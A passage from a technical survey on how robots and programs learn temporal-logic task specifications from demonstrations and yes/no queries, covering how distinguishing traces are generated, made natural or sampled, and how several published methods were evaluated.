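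With such a bank, no one has to write the arm's movements as constraints, but the questions can only use motions the bank contains. When Merker and colleagues had an arm carry a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat, relatively few of the stored motions kept clear of both. The robot therefore had fewer useful questions to ask about how a person weighs one against the other.

The kitchen example also shows that a feature can fail to match what people see. The robot measured its distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the knife could pass close to the stove's edge while the measured distance was still considerable. If a proposition such as "near the stove" used this measurement, its truth value in the program could differ from the person's judgment, even for a feasible motion.

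Traces recorded from real behaviour are feasible, so no model is needed to ensure this. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) includes real Formula 1 data in its experiments on learning from preferences, which use a version of STL with adjustable weights. But two candidate formulas may agree on every recorded trace.

### Randomness

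Most solver models leave out randomness. Danas and colleagues omit random effects and anything the robot can't observe, leaving both to a separate planner. Roy and Huang turn off rain and passenger relocation in the Taxi environment so that each action has exactly one result.

The usual model of a random environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how to construct an automaton that accepts exactly the traces an MDP can produce. The construction keeps every transition with a probability above zero, however small. The search over triples would also work on such a model, since it only needs to find one path to a disagreement.

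When a robot's actions have random outcomes, the path a model checker finds may depend on a very unlikely accident. Randomness also makes the question less clear. If the robot skids on a wet floor and drops a parcel, the owner may dislike the result and still think that the robot did nothing wrong. A yes or no answer about the trace doesn't show whether the owner was judging the result or the robot's behavior.

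### A robot that performs its own queries

In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), the robot performs the behaviour it is unsure about in front of the teacher. It starts with a belief that assigns a probability to each candidate LTL formula, and updates this belief after every demonstration and answer. A formula that contradicts an answer becomes much less probable but is not ruled out, so the robot may be able to recover from a teacher's mistake, although the paper assumes that the teacher makes none.

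The robot chooses the outcome whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 0.5. An outcome's probability of being acceptable is the total probability of the formulas that accept it. For example, a robot learning to set a table might consider two formulas. Both forbid placing the fork and require placing the bowl, but the stricter one also requires the plate to come before the bowl. The stricter formula has a probability of 0.3 and the other has 0.7. Placing the plate and then the bowl is certain to be acceptable, and placing the fork is certain not to be. Placing only the bowl has a 0.7 probability of being acceptable, so the robot does that and asks whether the result is acceptable.

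To find the actions, Shah and colleagues combine the state of the environment with the progressed forms of all the candidates, much as Roy and Huang do for two. A planner learns a policy by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for ending in the chosen outcome, 0 along the way, and −1 for leaving every path that leads there. It can handle random effects, which the solver models above leave out. Because the rule picks the outcome from the formulas alone, it may pick one that the robot can't bring about in its environment.

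They first tested the method with a simulated teacher, on tasks with up to five places to visit and five to avoid. Each run had two demonstrations followed by one to six queries, with 200 runs for each number of queries. They compared the method's chosen queries with queries made of random actions, and with extra demonstrations in place of queries. They measured similarity as the number of requirements shared by the learned and true formulas, divided by the number that appear in either. The chosen queries gave the highest median similarity, and their advantage grew with the number of queries.

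Extra demonstrations often made the robot confident in a formula that was too strict. Under the paper's probability rule, each demonstration that fits two formulas doubles the odds in favour of the one with an extra requirement. If a teacher happens to place the plate first five times, the odds that the plate must go first rise by a factor of 32. A query in which the robot leaves out the plate can correct the error, since the teacher's approval would contradict the extra requirement.

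In the study with people, 27 participants taught a real robot arm to set a dinner table, 15 in person and 12 by video because of the pandemic. Of these, 21 had to teach it to place all five objects, with the dinner plate, small plate and bowl placed in that order. The other six had to teach it that the dinner plate and bowl were required, the knife and fork optional, and the small plate forbidden. Each participant gave two demonstrations, judged three queries, then watched the robot do the task three times.

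The robot made no mistakes in these final runs, but its most probable formula was exactly right for only 16 of the 27 participants, and off by one requirement for another six. The median similarity was 0.83 (the abstract gives an average of 0.86). A robot can thus set the table correctly every time with a slightly wrong formula, as long as the error doesn't affect how that table is set. All participants used the chosen queries, so the study doesn't show how much the queries added to the two demonstrations.

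Performing a query guarantees that what the person sees is physically possible, but it takes time and working hardware. Equipment failures ended the sessions of three further participants. Performing queries also limits what the robot can ask. Shah and colleagues' robot could safely put a fork in the wrong place, but a robot shouldn't test how close a knife may come to a cat by moving a real knife towards one. Merker and colleagues showed their participants only simulated motions for this reason. A safety filter would have made real motions possible, but the robot would then have shown only acceptable behaviour, leaving people nothing to reject.

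## Making solver-made traces short, simple and natural

A feasible trace can still be strange. Suppose two more propositions describe the delivery robot's building, "the lights are on" and "the alarm is ringing". Neither appears in A = G(p → F d) or B = G(p → X(¬p U d)), so each can be true or false at any step of {p}; {p}; {d}. If the owner sees the robot collecting two parcels in the dark while an alarm rings, they may reject the trace because of the alarm, but the program will treat their answer as a judgment about carrying two parcels.

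The solver caused that, since it could have returned the same three steps in a lit, quiet building. But some pairs of formulas disagree only on odd traces, so even a better solver would have to return one.

### How irrelevant details get their values

A modern SAT solver picks a variable, guesses its value, works out what follows, and backtracks if it reaches a contradiction. If nothing contradicts the guess, it stays in the solution. *A Dynamic Phase Selection Strategy for Satisfiability Solvers* (2012) reports that the solver MiniSat guesses false by default. Debian's manuals *CADICAL(1)* and *KISSAT(1)* give true as the default for two newer solvers. MiniSat will therefore tend to put the robot in a dark, silent building, and the other two in a lit one with the alarm ringing throughout. *Designing New Phase Selection Heuristics* (2020) reports that almost all modern solvers reuse a variable's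 last value when they guess it again, so a solution can also contain values left over from failed attempts.

MiniSat favors setting variables to false by default, which can produce simple-looking traces but doesn't guarantee the fewest true variables. In *Minimum true variables*, a thread on MiniSat's mailing list, mkber... (2017) asked whether the solver was designed to make as few variables true as possible, as it seemed to do. One reply confirmed the default, and another warned that a solution with fewer true variables may still exist.

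The witness a person sees therefore depends partly on arbitrary details of the software. *The Power of “Why” and “Why Not”* (Nelson, Danas and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in Alloy. In its example, a user writes a specification of trees but forgets to forbid an edge from a node to itself. Alloy shows examples one at a time, in an order that depends on settings such as the choice of SAT solver, and the user may give up before seeing one with such an edge.

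### Finding the details that matter

A program can work out which parts of a trace make the two formulas disagree, then hide the rest or set it to its usual state. A solver usually gives every signal a value at every step, even if only some of those values cause the failure, so Ravi and Somenzi proposed reducing counterexamples this way in *Minimal Assignments for Bounded Model Checking*. In *Minimizing Models for Tseitin-Encoded SAT Instances*, Iser, Sinz and Taghdiri kept only the input values that matter and found that some solutions shrank by more than half.

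*Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* defines this kind of reduction for LTLf. An observation is the presence or absence of one proposition at one step. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of observations that guarantees the verdict, meaning that every trace of the same length that shares them gets the same verdict. Removing any observation from the set would break this guarantee.

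The only abductive explanation for the verdict "A accepts and B rejects" on {p}; {p}; {d} has four observations: a pickup at step 0, a pickup at step 1, no delivery at step 1, and a delivery at step 2. It leaves out the lights, the alarm, and whether there is also a delivery at step 0 or a pickup at step 2.

Nelson and colleagues' tool, Amalgam, uses a test that is simpler to compute. A fact is locally necessary if changing it alone would make the trace violate the specification. In {p}; {p}; {d}, the same four observations are locally necessary. But in {p}; {p}; {p}; {d}, none of the three pickups is, because any two of them are enough to violate B. A display that showed only locally necessary facts would therefore hide all three pickups.

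Hiding details also limits what the program may conclude from the answer. If the display hid the alarm, the program can't use the answer to eliminate a third candidate that mentions the alarm, because the owner never judged that part of the trace.

### When every distinguishing trace is a corner case

Compare A with G(p → X F d), which requires a delivery at a later step than the pickup. (The table of five candidates has the equivalent G(p → F X d).) Every trace that separates these two formulas has a pickup and a delivery in the same step:

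1. X F d implies F d, so a distinguishing trace satisfies A and violates G(p → X F d). At some step, then, p and F d are true and X F d is false.
2. F d is equivalent to d ∨ X F d, so d is true at that step as well.

How the program ranks these traces doesn't matter, since they all contain a simultaneous pickup and delivery. If the robot can't do both at once, the formulas are equivalent in its environment and the program can drop the query. If the robot can, the program could ask in words: "If the robot picks up and delivers in the same step, does that delivery count?" The program can then apply the answer as a general rule in later comparisons. But someone has to write the question, and the owner again has to interpret language instead of judging behaviour.

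A program can detect such cases by searching again with the odd event forbidden. For A and B, this search finds {p}; {p}; {d}, so the coincidence in {p, d} was avoidable. For A and G(p → X F d), it finds no trace. A method that covers all lengths can prove that none exists, which means that the two formulas differ only on traces with the coincidence, so the question to the user has to be about it. If the program forbids several kinds of odd event at once and the search fails, an unsatisfiable core shows which restrictions are enough to make it fail.

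### One pair of formulas, three "best" traces

Where ordinary traces do exist, the program needs a measure of what makes one trace better than another, and reasonable measures disagree. Let c stand for "the robot is carrying the parcel". The owner says "Carry the parcel to the customer" and demonstrates {c}; {c}; {c}; {d}. Suppose there are two candidates:

- F d: a delivery happens at some point.
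- c U (d ∧ ¬c): the robot carries the parcel until it has delivered it and is no longer holding it.

The second formula implies the first, so the program needs a trace that has a delivery but violates the second formula.

| Objective | Trace | Steps | True facts | What the owner sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | {c, d} | 1 | 2 | The robot delivers the parcel and is still holding it |
| Fewest true facts | ∅; {d} | 2 | 1 | The robot delivers a parcel it was never carrying |
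| Nearest the demonstration | {c}; ∅; {c}; {d} | 4 | 3 | The robot puts the parcel down on the way, then carries on |

The last trace differs from the demonstration in one fact, and the owner can probably say at once whether putting the parcel down is all right. The other two look like faults in the display. (Three more traces are one change away from the demonstration. In these, the robot starts empty-handed, isn't carrying the parcel just before the delivery, or is still holding it afterwards.)

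### Short traces

Breadth-first search and a rising bound both find a shortest trace, and short traces are quick to read. Small examples also seem to lose little information. Cunha and Macedo limited how many objects of each kind an example could contain, and raised the limit from 3 to 7 in problems with 16 candidates. Larger examples took much longer to compute, but no fewer were needed. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026), which tests a tool that learns specifications from lassos, tried trace lengths from 4 to 8 and settled on 6. Longer traces did not capture more complex parts of the original specifications. In both cases a program processed the examples, so the results don't measure how well people read them.

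The shortest trace tends to put everything into one step, as {c, d} and {p, d} do. Requiring a minimum length doesn't solve this problem, because the solver can add empty steps. For example, {c, d}; ∅; ∅; ∅ also separates the two carrying formulas.

### Few true facts

To keep LtlTalk's questions simple, Gavran and colleagues use Z3, an SMT solver that can also optimise, to minimise the length of the trace and the number of facts about the world that are true at the start.

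With two objectives there may be no single best solution, so Z3 returns one from the Pareto front, meaning that no other solution is better on both objectives. Suppose a program did the same for the carrying formulas, minimizing the trace's length and the number of true facts over the whole trace. Both {c, d} and ∅; {d} are on the front, since the first is shorter and the second has fewer true facts. The trace in which the robot puts the parcel down is longer than either and has more true facts, so this method would never return it.

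The result also depends on how the facts are written. Gavran and colleagues' constraints make every tile exactly one of wall, wet or dry. If all three count as facts, a grid of 14 × 10 tiles adds 140 true facts to the total however it is arranged, so a maze counts as no more complex than an empty room. Similarly, replacing the proposition "the lights are on" with "the lights are off" makes minimising true facts turn the lights on instead of off. The program should instead count departures from the normal state, which someone has to define.

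### Minimal and maximal examples

*Aluminum* (Nelson, Saghafi and colleagues, 2013) modifies Alloy to present only minimal scenarios, which contain nothing unnecessary. Users can then add facts and backtrack, and the tool can show which additions are consistent with the specification.

An ordinary SAT solver is enough to make a trace minimal. The program takes any solution, then searches for another that keeps all the false facts false and makes at least one of the true facts false. It repeats this until the solver finds no further solution. Each round removes at least one true fact, so the process must end.

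A minimal trace needn't have the fewest facts possible. Among two-step traces, {c, d}; ∅ is minimal because the formulas agree if either fact is removed, but ∅; {d} separates them with only one fact. Minimizing a trace reliably switches off the lights and the alarm, and every remaining event has a role in the disagreement. But it can also remove the context that makes the trace understandable. Starting from {c}; ∅; {c}; {d}, the procedure removes the two carrying steps, so the parcel arrives without ever being carried.

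A maximal trace has as many true facts as possible. In the maximal four-step trace for the carrying formulas, the robot carries and delivers at every step and the alarm rings throughout. Such a trace can show how much a formula permits, but it is not a natural question to ask people. Macedo, Cunha and Guimarães (2015), in *Exploring Scenario Exploration*, noted that Alloy gave users no control over which examples it generated. They treat minimal, maximal, closest and farthest examples as separate operations that a tool could offer. Whether people judge minimal examples better than maximal ones is an empirical question.

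### Soft constraints for usual behaviour

Soft constraints let a program describe what is normal without forbidding exceptions. For the parcel robot, the costs might be:

- 1 for every step with the lights off or the alarm ringing;
- 5 for a delivery when the robot wasn't carrying the parcel at the step before;
- 5 for still holding the parcel at the moment of delivery.

With the lights and the alarm left out, the trace `{c, d}` has a penalty of 10, `∅; {d}` has a penalty of 5, and `{c}; ∅; {c}; {d}` has no penalty. The solver now returns this last trace or another with no penalty, such as `∅; {c}; {d}`, in which the robot starts empty-handed.

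If two formulas differ only in corner cases, a solver with a soft constraint against such cases can still find a trace that separates them. The program can tell from the trace's penalty that the question is unusual. With a hard constraint, the solver would find no trace, and the formulas would look equivalent.

However, because the penalties are added together, six steps in the dark are penalised more than one delivery from nowhere, although the owner would probably find the darkness less confusing. The program can avoid this by minimising the serious oddities first and using the mild ones only to break ties. An engineer still has to think of the oddities in advance, but they depend only on the robot and its surroundings, so the same list can serve for every pair of formulas.

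### Staying close to a demonstration

A demonstration shows normal behaviour, so a program can look for a distinguishing trace that differs from the demonstration as little as possible. Groce's *Error Explanation with Distance Metrics* uses this idea to explain software errors. A model checker finds a failing run, and a second solver finds the most similar successful run. The differences between the two runs suggest what went wrong.

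*Formal Explanations* describes a related notion, the contrastive explanation, which is a set of observations that can be changed to reverse the verdict and from which none can be left out. In its example, a delivery agent must serve every request at the same step or later, and must charge at the step after any low-battery warning. The trace {req}; {req, low} breaks both rules. One contrastive explanation changes three observations by adding a delivery at step 0 and removing the request and the warning at step 1. Another changes only two, by adding a delivery at step 1 and removing the warning. Both are minimal under this definition, so a program must explicitly minimise the number of changes to find the nearest trace.

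Contrastive explanations compare traces of the same length, step by step. If the robot takes one extra step to reach the customer, the delivery happens one step later and the comparison counts several changes, though an owner would hardly notice the difference. A measure that allows for inserted and deleted steps would better match how similar the traces seem to people.

Changing a few facts can also produce a trace that breaks the rules of the domain. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies and recombines traces, and automata that keep every result consistent with background rules written in temporal logic. In its evaluation, the traces did at least as well as those of earlier methods on the usual criteria for counterfactual explanations. However, a genetic algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the nearest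 trace.

Closeness to the owner's demonstration also makes a trace harder to check. If only one fact has changed in a demonstration of thirty steps, the owner may miss it and approve the trace as if it were their own. The program can point out the change, but doing so also shows the owner what to object to.

### Likely traces

A program can use recorded runs to estimate how likely a trace is. Chakraborty, Shrotri and Vardi (2020), in *On Uniformly Sampling Traces of a Transition System (Extended Version)*, give every transition between states a weight and define a trace's weight as the product of its transitions' weights. If the weights are probabilities estimated from recordings, the program can give each transition a length of −log(probability). A standard algorithm can then find the most likely distinguishing trace by searching for the shortest path to a disagreement in the product of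 the two automata.

Multiplying probabilities favours short traces. Suppose 1,000 recorded steps include 100 with only a pickup, 90 with only a delivery, one with both, and 809 with neither. If we treat the steps as independent for simplicity, {p, d} has a probability of 0.001, while {p}; {p}; {d} has 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.0009. The program would show the owner {p, d}, although a pickup and a delivery coincided only once in the recording. If it considers only three-step traces, {p, d} also needs two empty steps, which lower its probability to about 0.00065, and {p}; {p}; {d} ranks first.

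An event that never appears in the recordings gets a probability of zero, so the search excludes it, just as an overly restrictive environment model would. Giving unseen transitions a small probability prevents this.

### Random samples

Sampling draws traces from a known distribution instead of taking whichever ones the solver returns. Choosing random inputs at each step isn't enough to make all traces equally likely. Chakraborty and colleagues give a small circuit with seven possible traces of four transitions. If its input is 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step, two of the traces have probability 1/16 each and two others have probability 1/4 each. No bias toward 0 or 1 makes all seven equally likely.

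Their tool, TraceSampler, counts how many paths of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on connect each pair of states. It draws a start, a middle and an end state in proportion to these counts, then fills in each half in the same way. In experiments it handled traces of a few hundred transitions and was the fastest method on over 90% of the benchmarks. It also accepts a set of target states, so a program could run it on the product of two automata and make the disagreements the targets. (TraceSampler samples sequences of states. To make the traces themselves equally likely, each state must also record the step that led to it.)

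General samplers for SAT formulas are an alternative, but many are less uniform than claimed. Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Uniform Random Samplers*, ran five statistical tests on seven samplers, and only UniGen3 passed as uniform. UniGen3 guarantees nearly uniform samples or none at all, but the number of clauses it adds grows quadratically with the number of variables, which can make it slow on large problems.

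A uniform sample can still consist almost entirely of corner cases. If pickups and deliveries may coincide, 23 three-step traces separate A from B, and 22 of them contain a coincidence. A uniform sampler would show the owner the other one, {p}; {p}; {d}, only once in 23 draws on average. Random traces also tend to violate assumptions about the environment. In *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*, randomly sampled lassos often did so, and Z3 therefore constructed half of the examples to satisfy the assumptions.

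### Variety

Semeráth, Nagy and Varró (2018), in *A Graph Solver for the Automated Generation of Consistent Domain-Specific Models*, list four goals for generated test models: consistency with the rules of the domain, variety, availability in large sizes, and realism, which means being statistically indistinguishable from models made by engineers. Tests of whether software works correctly mainly need consistency and variety, while tests of its speed mainly need size and realism. A trace shown to a person as a question should be consistent and realistic, but small. They also point out that logic solvers don't guarantee variety, so several solutions from one solver may be near copies.

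In a query loop, varied traces can reveal that neither formula is right. If the owner means A or B, they should give the same answer for every trace that A accepts and B rejects, yes for A and no for B. If they accept {p, d} but reject {p}; {p}; {d}, then either one answer is a mistake or they mean a third formula, such as G(p → d ∨ X(¬p U d)), which allows a delivery in the same step as the pickup but otherwise forbids a second pickup before the delivery. The owner would probably have given the same answer for two nearly identical traces. Testing a second, different trace takes an extra question, which the loop could skip if it assumed that A or B was right.

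### Why natural traces are often uninformative

The demonstration itself is the most natural trace, but it can't separate the candidate formulas because they all accept it. Other ordinary traces tend not to separate them either. If two formulas disagree on 10% of ordinary traces, the chance that they agree on 30 drawn at random is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Pairs that agree on many ordinary examples therefore tend to differ only on rare traces.

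Once the program has chosen a pair of candidates, it can look for the most natural trace on which they disagree. Choosing the pair is harder. The trace {p}; {p}; {d} splits the five original delivery candidates more evenly than {p}; ∅; {d}, which is the more ordinary trace. If the candidates are equally likely and the owner always answers correctly, asking about the first trace yields 0.97 bits on average and asking about the second yields 0.72.

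Now suppose the owner judges the ordinary trace correctly but gives the wrong answer about the double pickup one time in ten. The question about the double pickup then yields only 0.51 bits. The ordinary trace becomes the better question once the error rate on the double pickup exceeds about 4%. Someone has to measure this error rate by showing such traces to people, because a program can't compute it from the formulas.

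## Experiments in which a program answers the queries

Most experiments on distinguishing traces involve no people. In some, a program that knows the target formula evaluates it on each trace, so every answer is correct. In others, nobody answers questions, and the experimenters only check whether the target formula is among the candidates. These experiments can measure how many questions a method asks, how long the computer takes, and how often the target formula is among the candidates, but not how often a person would misjudge the traces.

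### LtlTalk on ten robot tasks

Gavran and colleagues wrote ten tasks for LtlTalk's simulated robot on a 14 × 10 grid. Each task has one demonstration, a target formula of size 2 to 5, and an English command such as "reach (4,1), but remain dry in the process". For each task, LtlTalk generated five candidate formulas of size at most 4 and asked questions until one candidate was left. They ran every task five times because the solver may return different candidates each time.

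LtlTalk ended with the target formula in 38 of the 50 runs. On average, it asked 2.4 questions per run and kept the user waiting for a total of 9.6 seconds. Most of the wait came before the first question, while LtlTalk built the solver's input for generating the candidates. Finding a distinguishing trace took less than a second on average. The number of questions was low partly because five candidates can lead to at most four questions.

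Neither the paper nor Gavran's thesis, which repeats the evaluation, mentions any participants or says who answered the questions. Both say only that the target formula served to check the result. But the answers must have been right in all 38 runs in which the target was among the five candidates, because a single wrong answer would have eliminated it.

The target ranked first in only 15 runs, so a program that took its best guess without asking questions would have been right 15 times instead of 38.

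All twelve failures happened because the target wasn't on the list. Ten were unavoidable, because two of the tasks have targets of size 5, above the limit of 4. LtlTalk still asked an average of 3.0 questions on one of these tasks and 1.8 on the other. The loop ended with a formula each time, and a user would have had no sign that it was the wrong one.

With the limit raised to 5 or 6, LtlTalk solved one of the two tasks but not the other, "get one item from (1, 2) and one from (3, 1)". It returned a formula that requires the robot to take the item at (1, 2) first. The command doesn't require this order, but the demonstration happened to follow it. A trace in which the robot goes to (3, 1) first would have exposed the mistake, but the loop shows a trace only if one of its candidate formulas holds on it and another doesn't.

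Gavran and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

- Without the scores that favour formulas matching the English command, LtlTalk found the target in only 9 of 50 runs.
- Without the assumption that no shorter beginning of the demonstration would have done the task, it found the target in 16 runs. The average number of questions barely changed, from 2.4 to 2.7, so a low question count is no evidence that a method works.
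- A second demonstration put the target first in 22 runs instead of 15, but it was among the five candidates in 39 runs, only one more than before.

They also tried computing all the distinguishing traces together with the candidates. This would remove the waits between questions and let the program choose the best question to ask first. But the average wait for the candidates rose to 70 seconds, and the solver reached its two-minute limit ten times.

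### Exhaustive comparison on 36 formulas

Roy and Huang tested their learner on 20 formulas over unrestricted traces, with three propositions and sizes from 2 to 7, and on 16 formulas in the Office, Taxi and DoorKey environments. The teacher was a program that evaluated the target formula. They used about half of the 5,540 runs to compare stopping rules and orders of rivals, and the rest to test hints. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%.

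When the learner compared its current formula with every rival, it identified the target in all 100 runs on unrestricted traces and all 80 in environments, for every order of rivals. The theorems predict this, since the target was always in the searched class and every answer was correct. The experiment mainly shows that the practical limits on the search did not stop the learner from identifying these formulas.

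In the experiments with environments, a run succeeds if the formula it returns agrees with the target formula on every trace the environment allows. Only 30 of the 80 runs returned the target formula itself, apart from differences in notation.

#### Counting the questions

On unrestricted traces, the teacher labelled an average of 16.2 traces per run. Ten of these were random traces that the learner drew before it had any candidates, and the other 6.2 were chosen to separate two formulas. The average total rose with the size of the target, from 10.6 labels at size 2 to 20.9 at size 7. Individual runs at size 7 needed between 13 and 32 labels.

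For the targets of size 7, the learner generated 3.9 million formulas on average. Halving a list of that length 22 times leaves one formula, so about 21 labels is close to what perfectly even splits of the list would need. (Many of the formulas are equivalent, so an ideal method could do with fewer.)

A person would also have to label the random traces. These have one to six steps, with each proposition randomly true or false at every step, so they are likely to contain odd coincidences. Starting with fewer of them may not save much work. In the delivery example, which also has a target of size 7, the learner started with only two labelled traces and still needed 20 in total when it got no hint.

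For the environments, Roy and Huang report an average of 12.5 labels, or 2.5 beyond the initial ten. The 2.5 is probably too low, because some runs had only five labelled traces in total and so can't have started with ten different ones. Identical traces probably count once, and all initial traces with a single step are identical because the agent always starts in the same state. If the initial sample was smaller than ten, the learner must have asked more than 2.5 further questions on average.

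#### Stopping early

The top-3 rule, which ends the loop when none of the three highest-ranked rivals leads to a question, saves few questions and often misses the target:

| Order of rivals | Unrestricted, top 3: target found | Labels, top 3 / all rivals | Environments, top 3: target found | Labels, top 3 / all rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest first | 92 of 100 | 15.5 / 16.2 | 40 of 80 | 8.7 / 12.5 |
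| Closest first | 64 of 100 | 13.5 / 15.9 | 40 of 80 | 8.6 / 12.2 |
| Farthest first | 100 of 100 | 16.1 / 16.1 | 41 of 80 | 9.5 / 12.5 |
| Most even split | 100 of 100 | 15.7 / 15.7 | 64 of 80 | 10.6 / 12.4 |

In environments, the teacher gave about two to four fewer labels per run with the rule, but 20% to 50% of the runs missed the target. The Office world was the hardest. When the rivals were ranked from smallest to largest, only 5 of 35 runs there succeeded, because the top three rivals were often equivalent to the current formula in that environment.

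Roy and Huang also checked whether random tests of the final formula would reveal these failures. On unrestricted traces, 30 tests exposed 38 of the 44 wrong formulas, and 60 tests exposed all of them. Comparing all rivals would have prevented the failures and required at most 2.4 extra labels on average. In environments, 60 tests exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas. With 300 tests, the number rose to 21: all 15 in DoorKey, 6 of 105 in the Office world and none of 15 in Taxi. The test runs averaged about ten random actions, and an agent that acts randomly for so few steps in the Office world seldom reaches the coffee machine and then the office.

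#### Time and memory

Roy and Huang ran the learner on the unrestricted targets with both ways of storing the candidates, an explicit list and a SAT formula. Up to a limit of 8, the size limit was one above the size of the target. For limits 9 and 10, they used the four targets of size 7 again:

| Size limit | Explicit list | SAT formula |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.9 s, 290 MB | 1.6 s, 356 MB |
| 7 | 1.8 s, 350 MB | 3.0 s, 415 MB |
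| 8 | 8.8 s, 702 MB | 22.4 s, 486 MB |
| 9 | 70 s, 3.4 GB (one run) | 2 of 8 runs finished in 10 minutes, 579 MB |
| 10 | not tested | none of 8 runs finished in 10 minutes, 709 MB |

These times cover a whole run with a teacher that answers instantly, including about 0.7 seconds to start the program. The teacher labels about 16 traces with either version.

In all 100 runs, the learner asked the same questions whether it compared formulas by progression or by building automata with MONA. The runs with MONA took at most 13% longer. Most comparisons needed neither method, because the fixed pool of short traces already contained one that separated the two formulas.

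Gavran and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about explicit lists. They let a program enumerate formulas for 20 seconds per task, and it found the target for only four of the ten tasks, or five when it used the English command to help order the formulas. Their SMT solver found the target for eight. The main reason is probably the number of propositions. When LtlTalk's robot takes a red circle from a tile that holds nothing else, six propositions become true, because the robot has taken one red item, one circle, one red circle, every red item, every circle and every red circle. A formula with three places for propositions can be filled in 27 ways with three propositions and in 8,000 ways with twenty.

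LtlTalk's solver needs to return only five good candidates, while exhaustive comparison requires the solver to return and block every consistent formula.

### Ten translations of one command

Danas and colleagues tested the parts of their system separately. On commands held back from training, the neural network's most likely translation was correct 78–80% of the time, and its ten most likely translations included the correct one 98–99% of the time. The higher figure is the accuracy the system would have if an oracle always picked the right formula from those ten.

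This coverage depends on test commands that resemble the training data. Danas and colleagues don't expect the method to work well on longer combinations such as "go to landmark one without leaving green room", because the training data has very few formulas of that form.

Preparing ten questions takes 3–20 seconds on the 8 × 8 grid and 1–2 seconds without the cells. The lower bounds reflect the solver's fastest case, when no trajectory satisfies a formula, and the upper bounds its slowest, when it has to construct one. Danas and colleagues expect real waiting times near the lower bound, because many of the network's translations are impossible to satisfy or equivalent to others. The upper bound is the better guide for lists on which most formulas need a trace.

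They estimate that the whole system would get 94–99% of commands right, depending on how accurately users answer. They took the users' accuracy from a separate crowd study and never ran the whole system. The range fits the assumption that questions lead to the right formula for 75–100% of the commands whose first translation is wrong, and never replace a right translation with a wrong one. But the robot has no information about which translations are wrong. If it asked about every command and the answers led to the right formula 75% of the time, it would get about 74% of commands right, fewer than the network gets right without asking.

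### Test sets for students' specifications

Cunha and Macedo's method writes all the questions in advance. They tested it on 28 requirements from three exercises for students learning Alloy, which concern a photo-sharing network, a production line and a train station. For each requirement, they built sets of 4, 8 and so on up to 28 candidates, each containing the correct specification and students' most frequent wrong answers. This gave 196 problems, each with a time limit of 60 seconds.

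The faster algorithm solved all the problems. For 28 candidates, the median test set had 14 examples, although five could be enough if every example split the candidates evenly. The algorithm that finds a smallest set solved fewer problems as the number of candidates grew, and for one requirement it failed even with four candidates. Its running time grew roughly with the cube of the number of candidates, while the faster algorithm's grew with the square.

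Of the four studies, only this one takes its wrong candidates from mistakes that people made when writing specifications. But the specifications are not temporal, and no person classified the examples. Cunha and Macedo believe that judging 14 examples is much easier than reading 28 specifications, but they didn't test this.

### Comparing the studies

| Study | Problems | Candidates | Who answered | Target on the list | Answers needed | Computer time |
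|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gavran and colleagues | 10 robot tasks, 5 runs each | 5 formulas | not stated | 38 of 50 runs | 2.4 | 9.6 s |
| Roy and Huang, unrestricted traces | 20 formulas, 5 runs each | every formula up to a size limit | a program with the target | always, by design | 16.2 | 1.8 s |
| Roy and Huang, environments | 16 formulas, 5 runs each | every formula up to a size limit | a program with the target | always, by design | 12.5 | 0.2 s |
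| Danas and colleagues | English commands for a robot | 10 translations | nobody | 98–99% of commands | not measured | 3–20 s, or 1–2 s without grid cells |
| Cunha and Macedo | 28 requirements | 4 to 28 specifications | nobody | always, by design | 14 for 28 candidates (median) | under 60 s |

The answer counts for Roy and Huang include the initial random traces. Their results are for exhaustive comparison with the smallest rivals first, while Cunha and Macedo's results are for the faster algorithm.

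The perfect success rates don't measure how often a real user's intention would be among the candidates, because the experimenters put the target there. Roy and Huang adjusted the size limit to each target, and they list removing this assumption as future work. LtlTalk used the same limit of 4 for every task, as a program for real users would have to, and failed on every run where the target was larger.

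A generous limit on formula size takes a lot of time and memory. For Roy and Huang's explicit list, raising the limit from 8 to 9 multiplied the running time by eight and the memory by five. Yet even a modest specification can need a formula larger than that. Gavran and colleagues give the example of a robot that sorts items of four colours into the four corners of its world. They put the formula's size at 15, and LtlTalk can't find it in one piece. Instead, they have the user teach the robot one colour first. LtlTalk generalizes from that command, and the user can then combine four such commands with "and".

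The more answers a method needs, the more its results depend on those answers being correct. Suppose a person labels each trace correctly 95% of the time, independently of the other labels. All of LtlTalk's 2.4 answers would then be right in about 88% of runs, and it would find the target in about 34 of the 50 runs instead of 38. All of Roy and Huang's 16 labels would be right in only about 44% of runs. Since one wrong label permanently eliminates the target, their perfect success rate on unrestricted traces would fall to less than half. A larger version space is more likely to contain the target, but searching it takes more answers, which makes an error more likely.

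With Cunha and Macedo's test sets, all 14 labels would be right about half the time. Many of the mistakes would be noticeable, because only 28 of the 16,384 possible labellings match a candidate.

The 95% figure is only an illustration. People may do better on some traces and much worse on others. Their errors also may not be independent, since someone who misunderstands one double pickup will probably misunderstand the next. Roy and Huang say the next step is a study with human users and noisy labels.

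## Studies of people reading solver-made examples

In a query loop, the owner compares a trace with a requirement that only they know, so researchers can't easily score the answers. Most studies instead give people a fixed standard, either an English sentence or a formula, and count how often their judgments agree with it. In other studies, people repair a faulty specification or work out hidden rules from examples. No study described here scores people against their own intention, so how far each result applies to the robot's owner depends on how closely the study's task resembles the owner's.

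### Robot paths and English commands

Danas and colleagues studied the task closest to a specification query. They recruited 100 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and each worker made 38 judgments about whether a robot's path fitted an English command. Other people had written the commands, and the researchers picked cases that had given those writers trouble. The researchers' estimate of 94–99% accuracy for their whole system depends on the result of this task.

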